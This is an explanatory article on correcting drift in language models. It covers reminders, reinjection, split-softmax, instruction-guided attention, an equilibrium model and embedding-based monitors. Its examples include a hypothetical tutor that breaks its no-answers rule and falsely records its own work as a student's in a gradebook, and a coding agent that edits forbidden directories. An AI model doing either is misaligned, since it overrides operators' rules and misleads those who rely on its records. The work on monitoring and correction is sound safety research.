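# Corrective interventions for drifting language models: embedding injection, role reinforcement and escalation

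## What is drift in a language model, and what counts as correcting it?

A language model drifts when it moves away from its assigned role, instructions or task during one conversation or one run of actions. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, but the text it processes grows with every message. Operators can respond without retraining the model. They can repeat the instructions, add text, alter numbers inside the model, delete part of the conversation or bring in a human.

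Suppose a school sets up a maths tutor on top of a commercial model. The school instructs it to be patient, to guide students with questions, and never to give the answer to an exercise. A student asks it to solve 3x + 7 = 22, and it asks what she could subtract from both sides. By the fifth exercise she is tired, and the tutor does the subtraction for her, leaving only the division. At the eighth, 5x − 4 = 31, she writes that she just wants the answer, and the tutor shows her the working and tells her that x = 7. It does the same for the ninth and tenth, and all of its answers are correct.

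The school's opening text is a *system prompt*, the operator's instructions that come before the conversation begins. The character, duties and rules in it make up the model's *role*. A *turn* is one message from either side, and a *round* is a message and its reply. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction in a footnote, and it is easy to miss when comparing conversation lengths across papers. The *context* is all the text the model can read when it writes its next answer. By exercise eight, the tutor's context holds three instructions and several pages of dialogue, including its own half-given answer to exercise five. The growing amount of text after the instructions is one suspected cause of drift.

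Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table then supplies a list of numbers for each token, called an *embedding*, as explained in *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models. Similar pieces of text get similar embeddings. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The model derives probabilities for the next token from the last layer. Separate embedding models produce one embedding for a whole sentence or passage, so that a search program can find texts with related meanings.

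If the school also lets the tutor open files and write in the gradebook, the tutor becomes an *agent*, a model that uses tools to act over a series of steps. Drift then has effects outside the conversation. For example, if the agent solved exercise eight itself and recorded it as the student's own work, deleting the conversation would not remove the gradebook entry.

### Problems that resemble drift

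If the tutor gives out answers from its first reply on Monday, though it didn't on Friday, the provider has probably replaced the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) uses "behavior drifts" for this kind of change, comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Providers make many updates without announcing them, so a tester can't tell from a model's name exactly which version is running (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*). Starting a fresh conversation is a fairly good way to distinguish a replaced model from drift within a conversation, because a drifting tutor starts well again and a replaced one usually doesn't. The check can fail, since a new version may also start well and then drift faster.

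People who maintain machine-learning systems often use "drift" to mean a change in the incoming data. JumpCloud's *What Is Drift Correction?*, a vendor's glossary entry, describes software that monitors for divergence between the training data and live inputs. The tutor would face this kind of change if the school opened it to chemistry students. *Agent Drift* (2026) lists inputs that move away from the training data among its explanations for why agents degrade over long interactions, so unusual input can cause drift within a conversation as well as being a separate problem across many conversations.

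A single wrong answer is also different from drift. If the tutor wrongly confirms in exercise two that x = 6, it has made an algebra mistake while keeping to its role, whereas at exercise eight it had abandoned the role even though its algebra was correct. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, which names tutoring as one of its settings, uses "intent drift" for conversations whose individual steps look correct while the whole moves away from what the user intended. An error can still lead to drift. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) note in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* that an invented answer may set off a chain of actions that ends in it. A single breach of the rule is harder to classify. If the tutor gives away one answer and then goes back to asking questions, the breach could be called a slip or a very short drift, and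 one reading is not enough to decide between them.

Not every change of behaviour counts as drift. If the teacher rewrites the rule halfway through the lesson, the tutor has a new role and should follow it. The student's plea doesn't change the tutor's role. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) makes the related point that people in conversation renegotiate how they talk when their goals shift. Its examples of drift are changes of stance that go unacknowledged and changes of register that haven't been negotiated.

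### Rules, personas and tasks

How drift can be measured depends on what the model drifts from. Li and colleagues use the term *instruction drift*, and many of their instructions are simple enough to check with a few lines of code. For "Always reply in French", a language detector returns the probability that the reply is French. The tutor's rule is almost as easy to check, because a program can search each reply for the solution.

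A *persona*, a simulated personality, has no such test. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) define *persona drift* as what happens when a model's behaviour progressively diverges from its assigned role. Their models play students with ADHD, whose inattention should show in how they talk about their school day. No single sentence breaks such a role, so judges have to rate a stretch of conversation. They would have to rate the tutor's patience the same way.

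*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the phrase differently, to mean movement away from the Assistant, a model's default character, as measured from the model's activations. The two uses can conflict. If a model is assigned the part of a sullen teenager and slides back into cheerful helpfulness, it is drifting from its assigned persona but moving towards its default one.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Their example is a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files but gradually starts editing forbidden directories. Most tasks can be done correctly in many ways, so El Hamraoui and colleagues compare a run with the set of all runs that would do the task faithfully. Drift begins at step *d*, called the *onset*, if the run matches at least one faithful run up to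 that point and can match none from there on. An unusual order of harmless steps therefore does not count as drift.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) also divides drift by mechanism. It uses *context drift* only for the loss or corruption of relevant information in the active context, and distinguishes this from *alignment drift*, a departure from intended policies or values. The two would look alike in the tutor's transcript, because the reply is x = 7 whether the rule lost its influence or the student's plea outweighed it. The behavioural categories overlap too. *ContextEcho* (2026), for example, studies persona drift in long coding sessions, where the model is also working on a task.

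### The corrective loop

Correcting drift means fixing a reference, measuring the distance from it, deciding whether to act, acting, and measuring again.

The reference can be the written rule, but there are other choices. Leins and colleagues take each conversation's own early behaviour, a score after the fourth turn. Dongre and colleagues use a second model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same history. At each turn *t* they compute

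$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the tested model's probability distribution over the next tokens and $p_t$ is the reference model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The choice of reference can decide the verdict. A tutor that gives away answers from its first reply shows no drift at all against its own early behaviour and a great deal against the rule. A reference model brings its own faults, and Dongre and colleagues do not treat GPT-4.1 as ground truth.

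A *monitor*, a separate program or model, measures drift by scoring the outputs. Ideally, measuring leaves the conversation unchanged. Li and colleagues take the history up to a given round, replace the user's last message with a fixed test question and score the reply, leaving the original dialogue intact. Asking the tutor whether it remembers its rule would be a poor substitute because, as Leins and colleagues observe, models can answer direct questions in keeping with a persona while their unprompted behaviour drifts away from it.

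A *trigger* then decides whether to intervene. It may be a schedule, such as every tenth turn, or a score that passes a threshold.

The mildest intervention is *role reinforcement*. A *reminder* refers the model back to its role in a sentence or two. Leins and colleagues use one that opens with "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt." *Reinjection* inserts the complete role description again. In their design, either text stays in the context only for the model's next reply. An operator could also leave it there, but each correction would then lengthen the conversation that the next one has to counteract.

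The system can also add retrieved text or alter the model's internal numbers, both of which are called "embedding injection". The school could instead remove text by clearing the conversation, replacing it with a summary, or performing a *rollback*, which returns the history to a point before the drift began. Rolling the tutor back to exercise four removes every reply in which it did the student's work, but it also removes the record of what she had learned to do by exercise ten. A rollback also requires someone to have found where the drift began.

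*Escalation* passes the case to a stronger safeguard, another model or a human, or stops the run. El Hamraoui and colleagues write that "rolling back the message history does not roll back the world." In the tutor example, a rollback would repair the tutor's context but leave the false entry in the gradebook.

The monitor has to score more than one reply after an intervention, because a drifted agent can return to its task for a few steps, sometimes by accident, and then leave it again. El Hamraoui and colleagues trace a run backwards to find where drift began, and they require several aligned steps in a row before concluding that they have reached the part before the drift. The monitor also needs a rule for when to stop intervening. *AgentTether* (2026), a supervisor for running agents, spaces out its interventions, avoids repeating a correction, and stops once the agent has completed the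 expected corrective actions, unless the agent gets stuck repeating a call.

### Two meanings of "embedding injection"

"Embedding injection" has no settled meaning. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, uses the term in its title to mean appending random vectors to a model's input. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) uses "raw embedding injection" to mean averaging the embeddings of a fact's parts and adding the result to activations inside the model. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) uses a similar phrase, "memory injection", for putting ordinary sentences about a user into the prompt, either directly or after retrieving them with an embedding search.

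*Retrieved-text injection* adds text to the model's context. The school stores its teaching guidelines as short passages and computes an embedding for each. When the student begs for the answer, the system computes an embedding of her message and pastes the passages with the closest embeddings into the context. One passage might advise working through a similar equation with other numbers. The stored embeddings are used only for search and never enter the tutor's model. KNIME's *Inject context into a prompt*, a software manual, stresses that the model has no special channel for such material and reads it as part of the prompt.

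*Vector injection* adds or changes numbers, and nothing readable appears in the context. At the input, *Memorilla* (2026) places memory vectors $m_1, \dots, m_K$ in front of the embeddings $P_q$ of the user's query:

$$X = [m_1, \dots, m_K; P_q].$$

Each memory vector has the same length as a token's embedding, so the unchanged model can process both in one sequence. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) intervenes deeper in the model, altering activations so that it corrects false statements again. The method uses matched pairs of queries, one that elicits a correction and one that elicits compliance. It averages the difference between their activations at a chosen layer and adds that average while the model writes. For the tutor, each pair would be a reply that withholds the solution and one that gives it.

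A school that uses a rented model over the internet can almost always add text, but injecting vectors requires access to the model's input embeddings or layers, which commercial providers seldom grant.

### Four outcomes of a correction

In this example, a monitor scores the tutor on each exercise from 0, where it gives the whole solution, to 10, where it refuses any help. The school wants a 7, which means plenty of hints but no answer. In the invented scores below, the correction comes after the fourth exercise.

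| Outcome | Exercises 1–4 | Exercises 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Slower decline | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |
| Temporary return | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 7, 6, 4, 3 |
| Lasting recovery | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 6, 7, 7, 7 |
| Overcorrection | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 9, 10, 10, 9 |

In a *slower decline*, the behaviour keeps getting worse, but less steeply than it would without correction. Over the last four exercises, the uncorrected tutor loses four points and the corrected one loses two. The correction has halved the drift, but the student still gets most of each solution. *Recovery* is a stricter standard, which requires the behaviour to return to what was measured before the drift.

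A *temporary return* meets that standard and then fails it. Anyone who stopped measuring at exercise five would rank it above the lasting recovery, 7 against 6. Dongre and colleagues offer a simple model that helps to explain how this can happen:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

The divergence $D$ at the next turn equals the present divergence, plus a systematic pull $g_t$, plus noise $\eta_t$, minus the effect of any correction $\delta_t$. A higher $D$ means more drift, whereas the school's score falls as the tutor gives more away. If the pull is still towards drifted behaviour, a single reminder lowers $D$ only temporarily, because the pull raises it again. On this account, a *lasting recovery* needs either repeated corrections or one that weakens the pull, perhaps by removing the text that feeds it. A claim of lasting recovery also has to state the length it covers,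 since four good exercises are weak evidence of how the tutor will behave with a student who does thirty.

*Overcorrection* carries the behaviour past the reference, so that the tutor now refuses even to explain what an equation is. In *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related fault in role-playing systems, which can fall into "robotic repetition" when their designers treat a persona as one fixed attribute. Many scores would miss overcorrection. Arike and colleagues measure movement away from the goal and record movement in the opposite direction as zero, so their score would show no drift in this tutor. Leins and colleagues trigger on the absolute difference from the reference, so they can catch a persona that has become too strong as well as one that has faded. Averages can hide the fault even on a two-sided scale. If half the school's conversations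 score 4 and the other half score 10, the mean is 7, which is the score the school asked for.

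## Why does restating an instruction change later answers?

Before exercise nine, the school's software could paste the tutor's rule into the conversation a second time. The first copy is still in the context, so the second gives the model no new information. It can still change the answer because earlier tokens don't all have the same influence on the next token.

Each layer of the model contains several *attention heads*. While the model processes a token, a head computes a score $s_j$ for every token $j$ up to that point and converts the scores into weights:

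$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

The head then takes a weighted average of the information from those tokens and passes it on. The weights add up to 1, so each new token takes some weight away from the tokens before it.

If the tutor's rule is 60 tokens long and an attention head weights all tokens equally, the rule gets 10% of the weight in a 600-token context and 1% in a 6,000-token one. Pasting the rule in again raises that 1% to almost 2%. In general, *n* copies with equal scores get as much weight as one copy with ln *n* (about 0.69 for two copies) added to each of its scores. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this kind of boost in a simplified model of attention. In that model, an instruction fails at any step where competing rules from the rest of the context outweigh it. Real heads weight tokens very unevenly,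 and their scores also depend on position, so a new copy just before the student's question may get much more weight than the original, or less.

### Two chatbots in conversation

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether a system prompt keeps its influence during a conversation by having two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other. One copy played the user, the other was the agent under test, and each had its own system prompt. In one pairing, the user had to respond "with lots of joy" and the agent had to reply in French. The prompts came from a set of 100 covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. Each conversation lasted eight rounds, and at each round the researchers scored the agent's answers to test questions from 0 to 1.

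Across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the agent gradually stopped following its own instruction. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The agent also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, as shown by its answers to that chatbot's test question. For example, the French-speaking agent would speak less French and become more joyful, as the other chatbot had been told to be.

The agent moved towards the behaviour shown in its context. Fading alone wouldn't produce that, since an agent that only lost its instruction should return to its default behaviour. But drift doesn't require a rival instruction, because the agent also drifted when the user chatbot had an empty system prompt.

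Both models are several generations old, but newer tests have found similar results. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations using constraints taken from real ones. Accuracy fell as the conversations grew longer, even with a single constraint, and sometimes by more than 11%. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an agent that talked with participants in a randomised trial and had a limit on the length of its replies. The agent kept to the limit in 82% of replies early in a session and 62% after the fifteenth turn.

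### The system prompt's share of attention

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues added up the attention weights that a head gives to the system prompt's tokens. They plotted this share, $\pi(t)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens so far, for one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. LLaMA2-7B is a smaller version of the model in the drift test.

The share stayed almost constant while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. Equal weighting can't explain this pattern, because every token would then take a little weight, whoever wrote it, and the share would decline smoothly. In this head, the user's messages seemed to cause the drops.

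One proposed explanation is geometric. A token's activations can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the arrows of the system prompt's tokens point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. A proof for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind these models, shows that tokens the model generates stay in or near that cone. A user's tokens can point anywhere, so they widen the cone, and the system prompt's directions become a smaller part of it.

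The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. It treats user tokens as random vectors, and guarantees that they fill the whole space only after about four tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-chat-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens, or eight times the LLaMA-2 context window. The cone may widen enough to matter long before that, but the theorem doesn't establish when.

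### Forcing a model to attend to its prompt

If the model pays too little attention to the prompt, one can make it pay more. *Split-softmax*, the method Li and colleagues propose, rescales the weights in every head after the head has computed them:

$$\alpha'_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_j & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to the system prompt,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

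The system prompt's share changes from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, and the weights still add up to 1. The operator chooses $k$ between 0 and 1, with smaller values giving a stronger effect. At $k = 0.5$, a share of 10% rises to about 32% and a share of 1% rises to 10%, so the proportional boost is greatest when the share has fallen furthest. The share has no minimum, because $\pi^k$ still falls as $\pi$ falls, though by a smaller proportion.

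They compared it with two alternatives. *System prompt repetition* inserts the entire prompt before a user message with probability *p*, which makes it a randomised form of reinjection. *Classifier-free guidance* runs the model twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of token probabilities:

$$\log \hat p = \log p_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}}).$$

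Here $\alpha$ is a strength setting, not an attention weight. At $\alpha = 1$ the model behaves as usual, and larger values shift it towards words that the system prompt makes more likely.

Any of these three methods can damage the model's other abilities if the operator applies it strongly enough. To measure this damage, the researchers asked the agent questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in the middle of its conversations. Accuracy fell as stability rose with all three methods, so the researchers compared them at equal losses of accuracy. Some of this loss may come from obedience, since an agent that keeps strictly to an unusual answer format can fail a multiple-choice test even when it knows the answers.

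For a given loss, split-softmax was at least as stable as the alternatives overall, but the results varied by round. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly in extended conversations. Split-softmax did better than repetition early on, but repetition did better later, when drift is worst. Repetition also uses much of the context. The comparison used five system prompts, combined into twenty ordered pairs, so the crossover between split-softmax and repetition could easily look different with other instructions.

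*Spotlight Your Instructions* (2026) presents a later method that also adjusts the share of attention given to chosen text while the model runs. The paper claims better instruction-following with no loss of performance, so the performance loss that Li and colleagues measured may be specific to their methods and models rather than a general effect of attention steering.

### Does lost attention cause the drift?

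Li and colleagues note that their measurements show only that attention decay and drift occur together. Many other things change as a conversation grows. For example, the model's own earlier replies accumulate, and *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) finds that replacing them with neutral acknowledgements brings later answers closer to what they should have been. Other papers, such as *DIAL* (2026), on steering models, nevertheless present decaying attention as the cause of instruction drift.

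Patel, Wang and Fan make a broader claim in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026). As Leins and colleagues summarise it, transformers cannot strengthen their focus on a task as interference from the context increases. A person distracted by a noisy room, by contrast, can concentrate harder. This limitation would explain why outside help such as a repeated instruction is useful. The claim doesn't establish how much of the drift in a given conversation comes from this limitation.

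A better test changes the attention without changing the text. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compares two prompts that differ in a word, in phrasing or in language, each followed by the same human-written passage. Any difference between the activations along that passage must come from the prompt. In trained models this difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ (again unrelated to the attention weights) between 0.55 and 0.7, so ten times as much text leaves 20% to 28% of the difference. In models early in their training, adding a bias to the prompt's attention scores, large enough to cancel the dilution, stopped this decay.

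That is fairly direct evidence that dilution weakens a prompt's trace inside a model. The evidence about behaviour is weaker. A mild boost that grew with the length of the text improved adherence to instructions and made the model only slightly worse at predicting text, but it also made the model echo the instruction in its answers. In conversations of several turns, Xiang found a trend towards better adherence, but it was no greater than with a constant boost of the same average size. The preprint has a single author, and much of the work was done on a model with 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

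Xiang also gives a reason to distrust attention weights as a measure of a prompt's influence. Trained models often put a great deal of weight on the first token of the context, called an *attention sink*, even though it carries no useful information. A system prompt comes at the start of the context, so it can receive a large share of attention even when its instruction has little effect. A prompt can also affect tokens that give it no visible weight, because tokens after the prompt have already absorbed some of its content and pass it on.

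#### Separate attention for the instruction

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, went further than split-softmax and gave the instruction an attention calculation of its own. Their *instruction-guided attention* applies softmax, the formula for the weights, once to the instruction's tokens and once to the rest of the context, then mixes the two results:

$$a = 0.6\,a_{\text{instr}} + 0.4\,a_{\text{context}}.$$

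The instruction thus contributes 60% however long the conversation becomes. Its share can't decay.

The researchers tested this in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 rounds (the paper calls them turns). The model obeyed a simple rule until the researchers planted one reply that broke it. Four rounds later, a program checked whether the model obeyed again. One method they compared was plain restatement, in which the next user message repeats the rule whenever the program detects a breach. The table gives the percentage of compliant answers in the longest conversations. "Format" covers rules such as answering in bullet points, and "restriction" covers the security and alignment rules, most of which forbid particular words or letters.

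| Model and type of rule | No correction | Rule restated | Instruction-guided attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 27B, format | 1.5 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemma2 27B, restriction | 58.0 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 7B, format | 46.9 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 7B, restriction | 66.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 |

Averaged over all rules and all three lengths, the method raised Gemma2 27B's compliance from 46.4% to 83.1%, a relative gain of 79%, which is the paper's headline figure. Plain restatement reached 77.6%, adding about 30 tokens each time, and did at least as well as the method on format rules. The method's special attention helped more with restrictions. Restating "never use the word 'green'" puts the forbidden word into the context again. Robinette and colleagues blame this kind of exposure for the failure of a wordier correction in the smaller model, and it may have limited plain restatement here too.

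In that smaller model, Gemma 7B, instruction-guided attention lowered average compliance from 56.7% to 41.0%. The researchers attributed the drop to "punts", answers in which the model avoids the question and usually ignores the rule as well. More attention to an instruction can therefore restore compliance in one model and reduce it in another. The success with Gemma2 27B doesn't prove that lost attention caused the original failure, since a strong enough push towards the rule could also correct failures with other causes. The experiments put the rule in a user message and did not test system prompts.

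*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much drift might have causes other than attention. In the paper, agents choose settings for software tools while their context contains stored memories that favour the wrong setting. The memories drew attention away from the user's request, especially where they shared words with the setting's name or value. Replacing those words with synonyms cut the drift score from 0.331 to 0.237, so the shared words accounted for a little over a quarter of the drift, though the memories may still have drawn attention through their meaning. The memories also shifted the model's activations in the same direction as explicit instructions do.

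#### Restated rules and the replies that follow

Restating an instruction can also affect later answers through the replies it produces. Robinette and colleagues filled conversation histories with replies that all obeyed a rule or all broke it, and this mattered more than whether the rule appeared once, in every user message or not at all. The smaller models followed the rule after a history of replies that obeyed it, even when the rule was never stated. If restating the tutor's rule makes the tutor ask a question at exercise nine, that reply stays in the context as an example for exercise ten. If the restatement fails, the tutor's reply adds another example of breaking the rule.

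This may partly explain why repetition did well late in Li and colleagues' conversations. Split-softmax would have the same advantage, however, since its good replies also stay in the context. Repetition also adds new copies of the instruction, so the amount of instruction grows with the dialogue.

Token counts are less able to explain why a short reminder works, because it only refers back to the persona and barely increases the persona's share of the text. It might raise the attention scores of the original description, which the model would then have to apply to the present conversation. Reinjection puts the description itself next to the reply. Leins and colleagues suggest that this makes the model's task easier, but they didn't measure attention. They also say a model might retain its role but fail to enact the relevant part of it, in which case repeating the description may not help.

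### Does drift settle at a level?

On a simple reading of attention decay, the instruction keeps losing influence and the behaviour keeps getting worse. Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off instead, and that reminders lower the level. In their recurrence for the divergence $D_t$, the *equilibrium* is the value at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they fit a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next, with $\eta_t$ again standing for noise:

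$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t.$$

If $b$ is negative, high divergences tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The expected change is zero when $D^* = -a/b$.

For Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, the fitted line has $a = 29.2$ and $b = -1.432$, so the equilibrium is 29.2/1.432, or 20.4. At a divergence of 25 the line predicts a fall of 6.6, and at 15 it predicts a rise of 7.7. With reminders, $a = 42.9$ and $b = -2.444$, and the equilibrium is 17.6. The researchers take the difference as evidence that reminders hold the model closer to its goal.

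These values are similar in size to those from their artificial rewriting task. In that task, a model had to rewrite a passage eight times as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for personal anecdotes and a more conversational style. The model received reminders at the third and sixth rewrites.

The more realistic experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with software tools serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. The model under test played the customer. One customer, told to keep its date of birth private, eventually gave it to the agent. Reminders of the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12% across three models. A judge model's ratings rose by 16 to 27%, from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

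On the judge's scale, a 3 means partially aligned with the goal and a 4 means mostly aligned, so the reminders produced a modest improvement. They probably didn't reverse much drift. Without reminders, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns and sometimes fell, which suggests that these models played the customer imperfectly from the start. With reminders, the messages from two of the three models also became slightly less semantically similar to the reference model's.

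The paper's figures for the size of the effect are not quite consistent. Its text mentions reductions in divergence of up to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B, and a separate table shows a matching drop from 0.42 to 0.29. But the main τ-bench results for that model show a drop from 5.83 to 5.39, which is 7%.

### Problems with the equilibrium model

A negative slope is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent draw from a distribution with a mean of 15, so nothing carries over between turns or pulls the model back. After a draw of 20 the expected change is −5, and after a draw of 12 it is +3. A line through these expected changes has a slope $b$ of exactly −1 and an intercept $a$ of 15, so $-a/b$ is the mean of the draws. Four of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues report lie between −0.96 and −1.25. They note that $b$ stayed negative when they resampled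 the conversations, but pure noise would give the same result.

The fits seem to use very little data. Eight rewrites give seven changes, and all six published rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven data points and no ties. The paper describes these correlations as below −0.7, but two are −0.32 and −0.54. Another fit puts GPT-4.1's equilibrium divergence from itself at 1.8, although elsewhere the paper reports that the model's divergence from itself is below 0.05.

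Subtracting the equilibrium from both sides makes the fitted line easier to interpret:

$$D_{t+1} - D^* = (1+b)(D_t - D^*) + \eta_t.$$

The factor $1+b$ is the fraction of a deviation that remains at the next turn. If it is 0.8, a reminder that lowers divergence by 5 still lowers it by 4 one turn later and by 3.2 the turn after. When $b$ is near −1, the factor is near zero, so a reminder would improve one answer and have almost no effect on the next. Taken at face value, most of the fits therefore imply that reminders have no lasting effect.

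For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the factor is −1.44, so a deviation of 1 above the equilibrium becomes 1.44 below it, then 2.1 above, then 3.0 below, and the swings keep growing. A fixed point is stable only if $b$ lies between −2 and 0, so this model could not settle at 17.6. The line is probably the wrong summary of the data, though read literally it means the reminders made a stable system unstable. The reminders arrived at only two of the eight rewrites, and a single line through turns with and without a correction would tend to mix the drops they caused with the rebounds that followed.

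The result for Llama-3.1-70B also conflicts with the paper's claim of a consistent downward shift, because the model's estimated equilibrium rose under reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The increase is small compared with the scatter in the data, so it doesn't show that reminders do harm. For the same reason, the smaller model's fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is only weak evidence that they help.

The theory has an error of its own. Dongre and colleagues bound the distance from the equilibrium by

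$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t\,|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the surviving part of a deviation, $\epsilon$ is the largest possible noise and $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the corrections. They say that corrections lower the equilibrium when $\bar\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$. In that case the last term is negative, and as the first term shrinks towards zero, the formula requires a distance to be less than a negative number. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\bar\delta = 2$, the limit is −2.

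This can be fixed by treating the corrections as a shift in the equilibrium and the noise as the source of the spread around it. A correction of strength $\bar\delta$ at every turn lowers the equilibrium by $\bar\delta/(1-\lambda)$, and the divergence eventually stays within $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ of the new level. In the same example, the equilibrium falls by 4 and the divergence eventually stays within 2 of it. Corrections weaker than the noise would also lower the equilibrium, but by less.

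Drift could still level off, and divergence did stay within bounds in these experiments. But the experiments were short, and Leins and colleagues found persona scores still falling when their conversations ended at turn 28. The repaired model's predictions are also worth testing. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a single reminder of strength 2 should lose 94% of its effect after four turns, while repeating it every turn should keep divergence 4 points lower for as long as the reminder continues to work.

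## How does a system decide that a correction is due?

If a reminder wears off after a few turns, the tutor will need another one, and the school's software has to determine when to send it. The software can follow a fixed schedule, such as a reminder after every tenth turn, without measuring drift, but the school needs some idea of how fast the tutor drifts to choose ten turns over five or thirty.

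A trigger based on measured drift needs a reference, a score for comparing the tutor's behaviour with that reference, and a threshold. The threshold is easy to get wrong. Leins and colleagues used each conversation's own early score as the reference and set the threshold at about 4.3 points on a 54-point scale. That was roughly one standard deviation of the starting scores across their uncorrected conversations, so it reflects how much conversations differ from one another at the start. But the threshold has to be large enough that random variation within a single conversation doesn't set off the trigger. If all the spread in starting scores came from such variation, and the scores were normally distributed, two readings of a conversation with no drift would differ by more than the threshold 48% of the time.

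In their experiment this hardly mattered, because the personas drifted so far that the trigger fired at all five opportunities in the median conversation with reminders. They found no evidence that triggered corrections worked better overall than scheduled ones. A trigger that scores replies also fires late, because the tutor has to give something away before its score can drop.

### Similarity to example texts

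One cheap score compares embeddings. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two of them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a monitor for coding agents that compares each prompt with 60 short example sentences, or *anchors*. The 25 positive anchors describe good habits, such as checking a new website by loading its live address. The 35 negative ones describe mistakes, such as writing a secret key into a program's files. For a prompt $q$, the monitor averages the similarities to the three closest anchors of each kind and subtracts. With equally weighted anchors,

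$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{a \in \text{top}_3(A^+)} \cos(q,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{a \in \text{top}_3(A^-)} \cos(q,a).$$

A prompt that scores above 0.05 is "aligned". A prompt is a "deviation" if it scores below −0.032 or if its similarity to any single negative anchor is 0.538 or more. All other prompts are "neutral". Only a deviation produces an alert, which adds the matching anchors to the agent's context.

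Wang calibrated these thresholds on 100 synthetic prompts, half aligned and half deviating. On the same prompts, the score reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a random aligned prompt outscored a random deviating one 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An early version that used maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" as anchors had an AUC of 0.51. Rewriting the maxims as first-person sentences about concrete tasks raised it to 0.79, and a multilingual embedding model brought it to 0.84.

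The last step, from 0.84 to 0.92, came from turning ten of the misclassified prompts into new negative anchors. The 0.92 therefore partly measures how well the anchors fit the test, as Wang acknowledges. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for prompts from real coding sessions, but Wang writes in the section on that test that the figures are still to come. A sample of 100 prompts is also noisy, as shown by a random scorer that got 0.44 when it should have got about 0.50.

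The monitor scores the user's messages, not the agent's replies, so it measures pressure towards drift. In the tutor's case, "just give me the answer" could raise an alert whether or not the tutor gave in, and a tutor that gave answers unasked would raise none. One advantage is that the alert can arrive before the bad reply.

The alerts had little effect, however. Wang gave six models 20 deviating prompts each, with and without the alert, and had another model rate the answers for safe behaviour from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the four behaviours rated, only resistance to invented past agreements showed a statistically significant improvement, of 0.071, and it would no longer be significant after correcting for the four tests.

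#### Opposite meanings, similar embeddings

A deeper problem with cosine similarity is that it can rate contradictory sentences as highly similar. Embedding methods learn what words mean from the words around them, and "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" occur in much the same surroundings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used an embedding model called MPNet to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

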